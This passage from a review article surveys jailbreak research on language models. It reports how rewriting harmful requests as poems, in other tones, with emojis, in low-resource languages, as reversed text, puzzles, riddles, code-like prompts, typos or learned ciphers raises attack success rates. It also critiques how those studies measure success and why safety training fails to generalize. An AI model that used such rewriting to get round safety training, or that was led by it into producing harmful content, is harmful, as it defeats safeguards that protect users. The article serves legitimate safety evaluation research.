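Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out which poetic features matter. Qwen3-14B, the model they tested, gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the benchmark's prose requests and 46.9% of the verse ones, close to the averages in the earlier study. They then took 30 pairs and added or removed one feature at a time. Removing the rhyme from poems that had drawn unsafe answers made 5 of the 30 answers safe. Adding rhyme to prose requests that the model had refused made 7 of the 30 answers unsafe.

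In those seven cases, however, the researchers had replaced obviously harmful words to make the lines rhyme, and they concluded that the new words had caused the change. To check, they moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems. No other vocabulary change consistently affected whether the answers were safe. They concluded that no single poetic device is responsible, and that an attack works because unusual style builds up and the words that the model has learned to refuse are missing.

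They also examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on the earlier ones. A simple classifier using these weights distinguished verse from prose 98.5% of the time. It correctly predicted whether a request would get an unsafe answer only about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing on a balanced sample. The model therefore seems to distinguish verse from prose, but this has little to do with whether it refuses.

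The laboratory has since tested other literary styles. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in five styles, including bureaucratic prose, theological debate and stream of consciousness, and tested them on 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, ranging from 37% to 65% depending on the style. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, at 17%.

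None of the five styles is plain verse. Every request also asked the model to interpret or analyse the text, so the increase may come from that task as much as from the style. The same uncertainty applies to stories with an analysis task. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 71.3% for these, although one of its tables gives that figure for only the ten best prompts.

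All of these follow-up experiments come from the same laboratory. No other group seems to have published a replication of the original poetry result.

### A change of tone

The simplest way to hold a request constant is to keep its wording and add text around it. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) inserted harmful requests from three collections into fixed templates, one for each of 11 tones, such as fearful, polite and threatening. In a second version, GPT-4.1 rewrote each request freely in the same tones. The researchers tested both versions on 16 models, and a judge model labelled the answers ethical or unethical.

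On requests from HarmBench, one of the three collections, the average success rate across the 16 models was 10.4% for the plain version, 19.8% for the templates and 36.1% for the free rewrites. (These averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model.) The templates are the fairer test of tone, because GPT-4.1 could also change the request itself in the free rewrites.

Even the smaller increase is probably an overestimate. Panda and Rai also report each tone separately, and no single tone averaged more than 13.8% on HarmBench. The higher figures probably come from counting a request as successful if any of the 11 tones worked, while allowing the plain version only one attempt.

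| Tone | Success rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% |
| Fearful | 13.2% |
| Kind | 12.2% |
| Sad | 9.8% |
| Polite | 7.8% |
| Flattering | 7.3% |
| Desperate | 4.7% |
| Angry | 4.4% |
| Threatening | 2.8% |
| Scolding | 2.7% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% |

If these rates cover the same models and requests as the 10.4% for plain requests, only three tones succeeded more often than a plain request, and only by a few percentage points. Hostile tones succeeded much less often, so being rude to a model seems to make it less likely to give harmful help, though the study doesn't show whether the same holds for requests for insults.

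### Emojis

Emojis can also make a request look playful. In *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the 520 AdvBench requests with emojis, and people corrected any rewrite that changed the original meaning. Some emojis replaced sensitive words, while others, such as a symbol suggesting a game, decorated the start of the message.

The experiment measured harmful compliance, although the paper's title uses the word "toxicity". GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that scored 5. For the fourth column, the researchers turned the emojis back into words but kept the rest of the rewritten request.

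| Model | Original request | With emojis | Emojis turned back into words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 65.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 47.5% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7% | 65.2% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% | 64.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 28.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 40.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 39.8% | 30.3% |

Removing the emojis eliminated most of the increase for GPT-4o and Llama 3, but only about a fifth of it for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rewriting had evidently made another change that mattered, such as replacing a demand for step-by-step instructions with a milder request for an outline.

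Cui and colleagues tested the two uses of emojis separately on a subset of 50 requests. Removing the decoration made no difference for two of the seven models and lowered the rate by 2 to 14 percentage points for the other five. Restoring the sensitive words but keeping the decoration lowered it by 8 to 34 points, with Llama 3's rate falling from 28% to zero. As with the poems, avoiding the explicit words seems to have mattered more than changing the tone.

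An emoji is also less precise than the word it replaces. When Cui and colleagues asked models whether such emojis conveyed a harmful intention, GPT-4o recognized it in 87 of 100 requests but Llama 3 in only 41, even though people may have agreed that the meaning was unchanged.

### Paraphrases and toxicity scores

A paraphrase should keep the meaning and change only the wording. In *ToxSearch* (2026), Shelar and Desell tested paraphrases along with other small changes and scored the toxicity of the answers with the Perspective API. Their experiment is therefore more relevant to toxic language than the studies of verse, tone and emojis.

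ToxSearch is an automated search that works a little like selective breeding. It starts with 100 questions from harmful-question collections, and the model Llama 3.1 8B answers each one. The program favours the questions whose answers score highest for toxicity, and a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B produces altered versions of them. After the first copy answers the new versions, the program keeps those with higher-scoring answers and repeats the process for 50 rounds. Shelar and Desell ran the search ten times.

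The table shows how each kind of change affected the toxicity score. The third column gives the share of attempts that joined the top group of questions, and the last gives the share that failed because the rewriting model refused or didn't produce a usable question.

| Change to the question | Average change in toxicity score | Joined the top group | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping words for synonyms | −0.06 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
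| Swapping words for opposites | −0.06 | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Filling in a blanked-out word | −0.06 | 5.6% | 28.0% |
| Adding a harmful idea | −0.06 | 4.1% | 39.3% |
| Negating the question | −0.07 | 4.5% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrasing | −0.07 | 3.0% | 40.2% |
| Changing the style | −0.07 | 2.5% | 40.6% |
| Adding spelling mistakes | −0.07 | 3.0% | 53.6% |
| Translating into Hindi and back | −0.08 | 4.4% | 20.1% |
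| Imitating the ten most toxic questions | −0.18 | 8.3% | 44.0% |

On average, every kind of change lowered the score, but this doesn't show that paraphrasing makes a model more polite. The search picks questions that have just scored well, and some of them will have done so by luck, because the model's answers vary at random and the program scored only one answer per question. Asking the same questions again, unchanged, would probably also have lowered the average score. Shelar and Desell don't report that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 0.07 drop the paraphrasing caused.

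Individual results varied much more than the averages. The standard deviation for paraphrases was 0.13, nearly twice the average drop. If the changes followed a bell curve, about three in ten paraphrases would have raised the score. A single paraphrase usually doesn't help, but a search that can try hundreds of variants benefits from the ones that do.

The kinds of change hardly differ in their average effect, except for imitation of the most toxic questions. Shelar and Desell report that the differences are statistically significant (*p* = 0.007), but their test statistic of 18.92 for 12 kinds of change, including two that combined pairs of questions, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.06. The kinds of change differ more clearly in how often the rewriting failed. Paraphrasing did badly partly because the safety-trained model that wrote the new questions often refused or gave something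 unusable.

Many of the changes also altered the meaning, some deliberately. Swapping a word for its opposite can reverse a question. Even the paper's example of a paraphrase turns a question about how to avoid being manipulated in a business deal into one about exploiting vulnerable people. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small edits in general than about paraphrases that keep the meaning.

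The toxicity the search found was also fairly mild. Shelar and Desell collected 437 of the most successful questions from all ten runs. The answers had an average score of 0.34 and a maximum of 0.60, so most fell below the usual cut-off of 0.5. When six other models answered the same questions, their average scores were between 0.16 and 0.24. Some drop was to be expected, because the search had chosen the questions for their effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

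A follow-up, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* by Shelar and Desell (2026), uses the same kinds of change but mainly compares ways of organizing the search.

### Requests in other languages

Translation seems the most natural way to change a request's words while keeping its meaning. *Low-resource languages jailbreak GPT-4*, a 2023 paper by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, drew attention to this method. Low-resource languages have little text available for training. A model's training data may include enough text in such a language for the model to interpret a harmful request, but few or no examples of refusals in that language.

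Researchers still test new models by translating harmful requests. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) tests recent Gemma and Qwen models on 100 harmful requests altered in nine ways, one of which is translation into a low-resource language. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crime, uses Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, chosen because they had the highest success rates in earlier work, and reports only the most successful attempt. These choices are reasonable for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, but they overstate the risk from a typical request in a typical language.

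In the newer results, switching to another language doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards. Neuwinger and colleagues found that translating harmful requests made one model more likely to comply and another less likely. Cui and colleagues also translated 50 of their emoji requests into four other major languages. Averaged over their seven models, the share of extremely harmful answers was 51% in English, 48% in French, 44% in Spanish, 43% in Chinese and 36% in Russian. The emojis stayed the same in every version, so the experiment didn't test plain translated requests, but it gives no sign that switching to another widely used language makes an attack stronger.

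A shortage of training text may not be the whole explanation either. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) argues that classical Chinese is a weak spot, despite its vast surviving literature, because developers have designed their safeguards for modern languages. If so, the weakness depends on how much safety training covers a language, and even a language with plenty of text may not be covered. But the paper's attack also searches for the most effective wording of each prompt, so the language alone can't explain its success.

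Translation can change what a request means. Suppose a user asks for a joke calling a neighbour a wet blanket, an English expression for someone who spoils other people's fun. A word-for-word translation might ask for a joke about damp bedding. The model would write something harmless, and the researcher would record a safe answer to a request the model never received. Mistranslation can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and so can the model's poor command of the language. A researcher could check for the first problem by having a fluent speaker compare the two requests, and for the second by giving the model harmless requests in the same language to see whether it answers them sensibly.

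## Reversed letters, ciphers and riddles that the model must decode

An encoded request, like a badly translated one, can fail because the model misreads it. A model that can't decode "egnops" as "sponge" won't write the insult about the neighbour's wit, however weak its safety training is. Most studies of ciphers and reversed text count that failure as a safe answer.

The attack success rate is roughly *d* × *c*, where *d* is the share of encoded requests that a model decodes and *c* is the share of decoded requests that it complies with. A model that decodes half the requests and complies with 80% of those has a rate of 40%, and so does a model that decodes every request and complies with 40%. The rate alone therefore doesn't show how often a model failed to decode a request and how often it refused one. The formula also implies that a model may become easier to attack as it gets better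 at puzzles, if its safety training doesn't improve as well.

Of the experiments below, only the two on puzzles and code-like prompts dealt with toxic language. The others measured compliance with harmful requests in general.

### Why reversed spelling is hard to read

A language model reads text in tokens, not letters, and a common word such as "sponge" may be a single token. The model receives each token as a list of numbers, which may not record the word's spelling. A reversed word is rarely a single token, so the model receives it in fragments, perhaps "eg", "n" and "ops". To read it, the model has to work out the letters in each fragment, reverse the whole sequence and recognize the result.

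In *FlipAttack*, Liu, He and colleagues (2024) found that a set of harmful requests averaged 13.9 tokens in normal spelling and 30.7 with the letters reversed. Reversing the order of the words but not their letters hardly changed the average (14.1).

Even ordinary spelling requires some computation from a model. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models with about 7 billion parameters each to spell single tokens of five or more letters. Llama 3 spelled 94% of them perfectly and Amber 59%. Hiraoka and Inui then trained small classifiers to predict the letters from each model's internal numbers. For three of the models, the classifiers could identify the first letter more than 80% of the time from the numbers that first represent a token, but they identified later letters less often. They could recover the full spelling only further into the network,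 about 45% of the way through in Llama 3. The models apparently reconstruct most of a word's spelling instead of looking it up.

These tests involved only forward spelling. Reversing text also depends on knowing each letter's position, and *CharBench* (2025), a large test of letter-level tasks, suggests that models are particularly weak at this. Average accuracy was as low as 32.3% on some of its tasks, and models did worse at locating letters inside longer tokens.

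Models can still understand text that arrives one letter at a time. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes how they rebuild whole words internally and rely on those. Something similar can happen with ciphers once a model has learned them. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 to read five ciphers. A detector that looks for harmful meaning inside the model then worked much better on enciphered requests, scoring 98.85% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This is fairly direct evidence that the harmful meaning is hard to find in the model until the model can decode the request.

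### Tests of reversed text

Liu and colleagues ran the main published test of reversed text. They gave eight models the 520 AdvBench requests in reversed form, trying each request once per model, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On average, 79% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers also asked the models to restore 200 harmless reversed prompts, with and without worked examples.

| Model | Harmless text restored | Restored with examples | Attack success rate |
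|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.5% | 99.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94.9% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 98.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 78.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.0% | 81.5% | 61.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8% | 53.4% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.8% | 90.5% | 27.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.9% | 39.2% | 94.0% |

Liu and colleagues chose a different version of the attack for each model, which explains why Mixtral and GPT-3.5 were easy to attack even though they were bad at restoring text. GPT-3.5's version reversed the order of the words but not their spelling, and Mixtral's included hints that revealed parts of the original wording. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict the idea that a model must decode a request before it can comply. With a basic version of letter reversal, the attack succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 98% on GPT-4 Turbo, which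 is much closer to what their decoding ability would predict. Decoding isn't enough to make a model comply, however, since Llama 3.1 405B could restore most of the text when given examples but seldom complied.

The 79% is therefore a poor estimate of what reversed letters achieve. Liu and colleagues tried four kinds of reversal, and reversing only the word order had the highest average success rate across the eight models, at 66%. The prompts also told the models to set safety concerns aside. The researchers varied the kind of reversal and the amount of guidance but never left the request unreversed, so the effect of those instructions alone is unclear. The attack may be weaker for toxic language, since Liu and colleagues list hate speech among the categories in which it still needed improvement.

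The attack's measured success rate against Llama 3.1 405B also depended heavily on the scoring method. It rose from 27.5% to 84% when the researchers only searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. Many answers were apparently neither refusals nor real help, as one would expect if the model had lost track of the request.

Liu and colleagues think reversal works because language models process text from left to right. To test this, they added random characters to harmless prompts and measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. The average was 75 for the original prompts, 477 with the characters at the end and 816 with them at the beginning. They concluded that disrupting the start of a sentence harms a model's understanding the most. But a model can predict a text well without understanding it. In the same study, harmful requests in Morse code had an average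 perplexity of 12, compared with 50 in plain English, presumably because dots and dashes are repetitive.

### Puzzles that hide one word

In *The TIP of the Iceberg*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) tested a wider range of puzzles, and a toxic message was one of the four kinds of output they tried to elicit. In their Task-in-Prompt attack, most of the request is in ordinary English, but the model has to solve a puzzle to recover one revealing word. Their benchmark, PHRYGE, contains ten kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty, and the easiest versions often give away the answer.

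The researchers first tested whether six models would refuse direct requests for a toxic message to an enemy, instructions on counterfeiting money and pirating a film, and advice on self-harm. Each model received every request 100 times and always refused. All six could also solve the puzzles at least at the easiest level.

The researchers then combined the puzzles with the same four goals in two ways. They either asked for the content directly or asked what a certain kind of person would say. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which was also one of the six models under test, to judge whether each answer supplied the forbidden content. Its judgment was correct for 92 of the 100 answers that the researchers checked by hand. It gave only a yes or no, so the results show whether a model wrote a toxic message but not how toxic it was.

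The models' best success rates for the toxic message ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's results for each puzzle and level.

| Model | Best rate | Average, with an imagined speaker | Average, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 55% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 78% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 100% | 77% | 10% |
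| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 58% | 16% |
| Mistral Nemo | 100% | 64% | 8% |
| All six | | 70% | 22% |

Each best rate is the highest of 60 results (ten puzzles, three levels and two ways of asking). The highest of many results is usually well above the typical one, even when they differ only by luck. If 60 people each toss ten coins, somebody will almost certainly get eight or more heads. Some of the differences between puzzles are surely real, but the best rate is still what an attacker would get by trying all 60 combinations and keeping the most successful one.

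Berezin and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs only two attempts on average, but they overlook that this applies only to someone who already knows which of the 60 versions to use. They base the estimate on the lowest of their best success rates, 0.55 for Llama 3.2 on counterfeiting, and 1/0.55 is about 1.8.

Some of the perfect scores may also rest on less evidence than they seem to. With an imagined speaker, 29 of Gemma 2's 30 results were exactly 0 or 1. This suggests that the model gave nearly the same answer each time. If so, repeating a trial many times adds little evidence beyond the first run.

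The imagined speaker raised the average for toxic messages from 22% to 70%. Berezin and colleagues did not test the speaker without a puzzle, so part of the 70% may be unrelated to decoding. They conclude that models were especially likely to write toxic messages, possibly because safety training concentrates on physical harm. With the speaker, toxic messages did have the highest average of the four goals, ahead of piracy (42%), counterfeiting (36%) and self-harm (25%). Without the speaker, they ranked third, behind piracy (32%) and counterfeiting (30%) and ahead of self-harm (2%).

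### Hard puzzles and easy ones

A weak model can fail to solve a hard puzzle, and a strong model may refuse an easy one because the request is still obvious. When the goal was counterfeiting and the prompt included a speaker, Mistral Nemo's average fell from 79% on the easiest puzzles to 33% on the hardest. Berezin and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to models failing to solve the puzzle. GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote a toxic message 26% of the time on the easiest puzzles and about 70% of the time on the other two levels.

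The second problem was less common than the first. Without a speaker, every model except GPT-4o wrote toxic messages most often at the easiest level. The six-model average was 36% at that level and 14% at the hardest. The easiest prompts often contained the answer, so how well the word was hidden can't explain why these models complied. The plain request never worked, so it seems that simply putting it in a puzzle was sometimes enough.

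Liu and colleagues found that asking models to work through reversed text step by step raised the attack's success rate by 17 percentage points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but cut it almost to zero on GPT-4o mini. They suspect that the extra steps help a model notice that a request is harmful. In one failed attack, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded request and then declined it.

### Riddles compared with letter ciphers

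Berezin and colleagues found that riddles were the most consistently successful of their puzzles, though for toxic messages this was true only when the prompt included a speaker. The table shows averages across all six models and three levels.

| Puzzle | With an imagined speaker | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Riddle | 90% | 13% |
| Base64, a standard computer encoding | 75% | 26% |
| Binary numbers | 74% | 27% |
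| Phone-keypad digits | 71% | 15% |
| Radio alphabet | 71% | 23% |
| Morse code | 67% | 36% |
| Caesar cipher, a fixed shift along the alphabet | 66% | 10% |
| Vigenère cipher, shifts that follow a keyword | 65% | 18% |
| Python code | 64% | 32% |
| Atbash cipher, a mirrored alphabet | 61% | 18% |

Berezin and colleagues point out that a riddle conveys a word's meaning without stating the word, which may make it harder for a model to detect. Riddles also suit how models process text, because the clues are ordinary words and the model doesn't have to work with individual letters. Riddles probably tolerate mistakes better than ciphers, too. One mistake in a cipher can leave the model with a meaningless string, but a model that answers a riddle about "toxic" with "poisonous" can still write a nasty message.

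None of this explains why, without a speaker, riddles had the second-lowest average, above only the Caesar cipher. Failure to solve the riddles can't be the reason, because the same models had solved similar ones when there was a speaker. Riddles also don't always need a speaker, since for film piracy they averaged 68% without one, compared with 21% for the Caesar cipher. A riddle about toxicity may hint at hostility in a way that a riddle about piracy doesn't, but the study doesn't test this.

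### Requests written as code

In *Probing AI Safety with Source Code*, Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make a text more toxic, either in a plain sentence or in a line resembling computer code. Anyone can read the code version, so it is closer to a reworded request than an encoded one. The texts were 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 200 from each tenth of the toxicity scale. The researchers measured toxic language by generating five outputs for each prompt and keeping the highest Perspective score.

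They also fed the most toxic output back into the model and repeated the code request for 15 rounds. The table gives the average scores. All the tests were in English except those in the last two rows.

| Model | Plain instruction | Code, one round | Code, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| WizardLM 2 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
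| DeepSeek V3 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Hindi | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Indonesian | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Narayan and colleagues report that the code version increased toxicity by 300% on average and 16.5 times for GPT-4 Turbo. Both figures compare 15 rounds of code with a plain instruction that may have been run for only one round, since the paper gives only one score per model for it. After one round of code, the seven models' average score in English was 0.61, about 40% higher than the 0.44 for the plain instruction. Llama 3's score barely changed and GPT-3.5's fell.

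The 300% average increase also depends heavily on GPT-4 Turbo, which started so close to zero that its increase was 1,550%. Without it, the average increase is 64%, even after 15 rounds. Still, the share of prompts for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote something toxic rose from zero to 62% in one round, though only the form of the request had changed.

The multiples for different languages are misleading for the same reason. After 15 rounds, GPT-3.5's toxicity had risen by a factor of 1.26 in English, 2.05 in Hindi and 2.39 in Indonesian, but the final scores were 0.96, 0.88 and 0.98, so Hindi ended up the least toxic. English has the smallest multiple because GPT-3.5 was already very toxic in English with the plain instruction. After one round, the code version had raised the average score in Hindi and Indonesian but lowered it in English. Perspective's uneven scoring of different languages could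 account for some of that difference.

### Random spelling mistakes

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether random changes to the text of a harmful request are enough to weaken a model's safeguards. If they are, an attacker doesn't need a puzzle. The researchers took 450 requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and made 25 versions of each, either by changing, adding or deleting about 5% of the characters or by inserting a random string of similar length. They counted a request as successful if enough of the 25 answers complied, and set the threshold to limit the judge model's false alarms.

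The largest increases in success rate from random changes ranged from 11 to 21 percentage points across the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. Scattered letter changes were often about twice as effective as an inserted string. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered changes work better because they break up more of the original tokens while leaving the meaning clear. GPT-4o was less affected. It complied with 34.9% of the unaltered requests, and deleting letters, the most effective change, raised this by 9.3 percentage points.

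Much of the increase seems to come from having 25 attempts. In the main experiment, the models always chose the most likely next token, so an unaltered request had only one possible answer. When the researchers let the models choose tokens with some randomness and gave the unaltered requests 25 attempts too, adding spelling mistakes generally made success less likely. Deleting letters still helped with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Alterations that need no real decoding can therefore weaken some models' safeguards, but the effect is modest and depends on the kind of alteration.

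### Tests published in 2026

Much of the recent work on encoded requests uses small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the simplest encodings rarely succeed against them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested Base64, a fixed letter shift and removing all vowels on five such models. Before the researchers added their own defence, these encodings succeeded 1.3% of the time on average. Removing vowels, which leaves a text fairly readable, worked best, at 3.5% on average and 9% on Llama 3.

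The near-zero rates for Base64 may be weak evidence of safety training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that none of the four small models they tested could read it. They also sent harmless requests in the same encodings as the harmful ones, a check that few other researchers make. The table shows how often each model refused when the researchers replaced ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The models could decode this text at least 88% of the time. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

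| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, lookalike letters | Harmless, lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When tested only on harmful requests, all four models appear safe against this encoding, and Mistral appears far safer than it does in plain English. But Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and was refusing nearly all of both, so an attack success rate alone would wrongly suggest that it recognized harm.

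Zhang and colleagues also sent plain text with the instructions that normally accompany an encoded request. Those instructions accounted for the loss of discrimination in two of the four models, and the altered letters accounted for it in a third model. A different encoding, a bold mathematical alphabet that every model except Mistral could read perfectly, did weaken the safeguards of Llama and Tülu. Llama refused only 59% of harmful requests in this alphabet, and Tülu refused 44%.

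There is much less evidence on the leading models. Liu and colleagues noted in their original study that reversed text seemed less effective against o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. But *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn an unfamiliar cipher without extra training, and that their safeguards weaken or fail when they communicate in it. Nobody seems to have repeated the letter-reversal or Task-in-Prompt tests on the leading models of late 2026, so there are no comparable success rates for them.

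## Why safety training holds for some forms of a request and not others

A model has to decode a request to comply with it, but this doesn't explain why a model that understands a request refuses it in one form and answers it in another. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and many later papers start from them. Other researchers have since tested these ideas by teaching models a new code and by measuring what happens inside a model as it processes text. Nearly all of this work concerns compliance with harmful requests in general, not toxic language.

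### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Safety training can fail through competing objectives, when training to follow instructions, often together with training to continue text plausibly, conflicts with training to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this by telling models how to begin their answers. A request for an enthusiastic opening is harmless in itself, so the model's training favours following it. Once the model has written that opening, a refusal would be an odd way to continue. Of 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with seven (22%) when asked to open enthusiastically, two (6%) when asked to open with a plain greeting and one (3%) with no such instruction.

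Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can handle inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. A base model learns from a wide variety of text, including computer encodings such as Base64, while safety training uses a much narrower set of examples. The model may therefore learn to carry out Base64 requests without learning to refuse harmful ones. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read Base64 and complied with only 3% of the requests, but GPT-4 could read it and complied with 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, because larger models learn to read more kinds of text that their safety training doesn't cover.

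Even Base64 isn't a pure case of mismatched generalization, because the form of the answer evidently mattered as well as the form of the request. GPT-4 complied 34% of the time when the request was in Base64 and asked for a Base64 answer, 9% when only the request was in Base64, and 6% when only the answer had to be.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third cause, lack of robustness. It applies to harmful requests that safety training covers with too few examples, so that small changes to a request can make the model comply. Random spelling mistakes might work this way. The difference from mismatched generalization, where training includes no such examples, is one of degree.

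Wei and colleagues didn't compare translations, poems and reversed letters, but their two explanations imply different results for each.

| Form of the request | Prediction from competing objectives | Prediction from mismatched generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Text-processing task | Models comply most with the tasks that their training rewarded most strongly | Models comply most with the tasks for which they saw the fewest refusals |
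| Verse | Rhyme in the request matters little, but a demand for a rhyming answer weakens refusal | Failures increase as models get better at understanding verse, and decrease after training on refusals of verse |
| Reversed letters | Instructions to decode and answer weaken refusal even when the letters are in their normal order | Failures are rare until the model can read the text, then common until it has seen refusals in reversed text |

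The predictions for text-processing tasks are hard to test because developers seldom publish their training data. For altered letters, Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports both explanations. The accompanying instructions made some models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the letters themselves did the same to another model.

Safety training can also teach a model to refuse requests because of their form rather than their harmfulness. Claude v1.3 resisted nearly all the role-play attacks that Wei and colleagues tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. But it also failed to answer a harmless question about a unicorn when the question was put in two of the four role-play prompts. For every harmful request in the set, at least one other kind of attack succeeded.

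### Teaching models a new code

To test mismatched generalization directly, researchers need text that a model can read well but that wasn't in its safety training. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) created such text by replacing each letter with another by a fixed rule, so that "sponge" might become "vsrqjh". The rule is reversible, so the text loses no information, and it is simple enough that the text isn't inherently hard to read. The researchers then taught models to read the altered text and compared how well ability and refusal carried over to it.

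Let *x* be a plain text, *T(x)* its altered version and *f* the model. The model may answer in altered letters too, so an operation Π turns every answer back into plain English before scoring. Li and colleagues define utility, *U*, as the score on exam questions, and alignment failure, *A*, as the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests. Each has a value for original text (*o*) and transformed text (*t*):

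*U*ₒ = average of *U*(Π(*f*(*x*))), *U*ₜ = average of *U*(Π(*f*(*T*(*x*))))

*A*ₒ = average of *A*(Π(*f*(*x*))), *A*ₜ = average of *A*(Π(*f*(*T*(*x*))))

If refusal carried over as well as ability did, the values in both pairs would stay close. The researchers measured utility with 100 questions from each of three standard tests, on general knowledge, school science and mathematics. They measured alignment failure with 100 AdvBench requests, and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both rated it at least 3 out of 5. A person checked 100 of GPT-4.1 mini's answers and agreed with the judges on 96.

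The table shows scores on plain text followed by scores on altered text. Except in the first row, the models had received extra training on altered text.

| Model | General knowledge | School science | Mathematics | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, before training | 79.3% → 0% | 90.7% → 0% | 85.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7% → 53.0% | 89.0% → 90.0% | 83.0% → 88.0% | 13.3% → 74.3% |
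| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 57.3% → 72.3% | 63.3% → 64.3% | 3.7% → 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 36.7% → 28.0% | 78.7% → 65.0% | 54.7% → 55.3% | 18.7% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% → 40.0% | 75.0% → 68.3% | 75.0% → 4.7% | 3.7% → 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.3% → 29.0% | 75.0% → 68.7% | 52.7% → 54.0% | 80.3% → 78.0% |

Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 mini couldn't read the altered text, so it gave no correct answers and no harmful ones. Afterwards it answered most exam questions about as well in altered letters as in plain ones, but it gave harmful answers more than five times as often when requests were in altered letters. The training also lowered its general knowledge score on plain text from 79.3% to 62.7%. Mistral showed no such gap in harmful answers because it already complied with most harmful requests in plain English.

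Li and colleagues also taught two models the code without changing the models, by putting about 10,000 tokens of examples in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% on plain text to 43.0% on altered text, while its exam scores fell by at most 7.3 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12%. In a separate test on Gemini, the researchers replaced the new code with reversed text from Liu and colleagues' attack. Harmful answers rose from 1.0% to 23.3%, while mathematics scores fell only from 90.3% to 88.7%.

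### Did the examples teach the models to comply?

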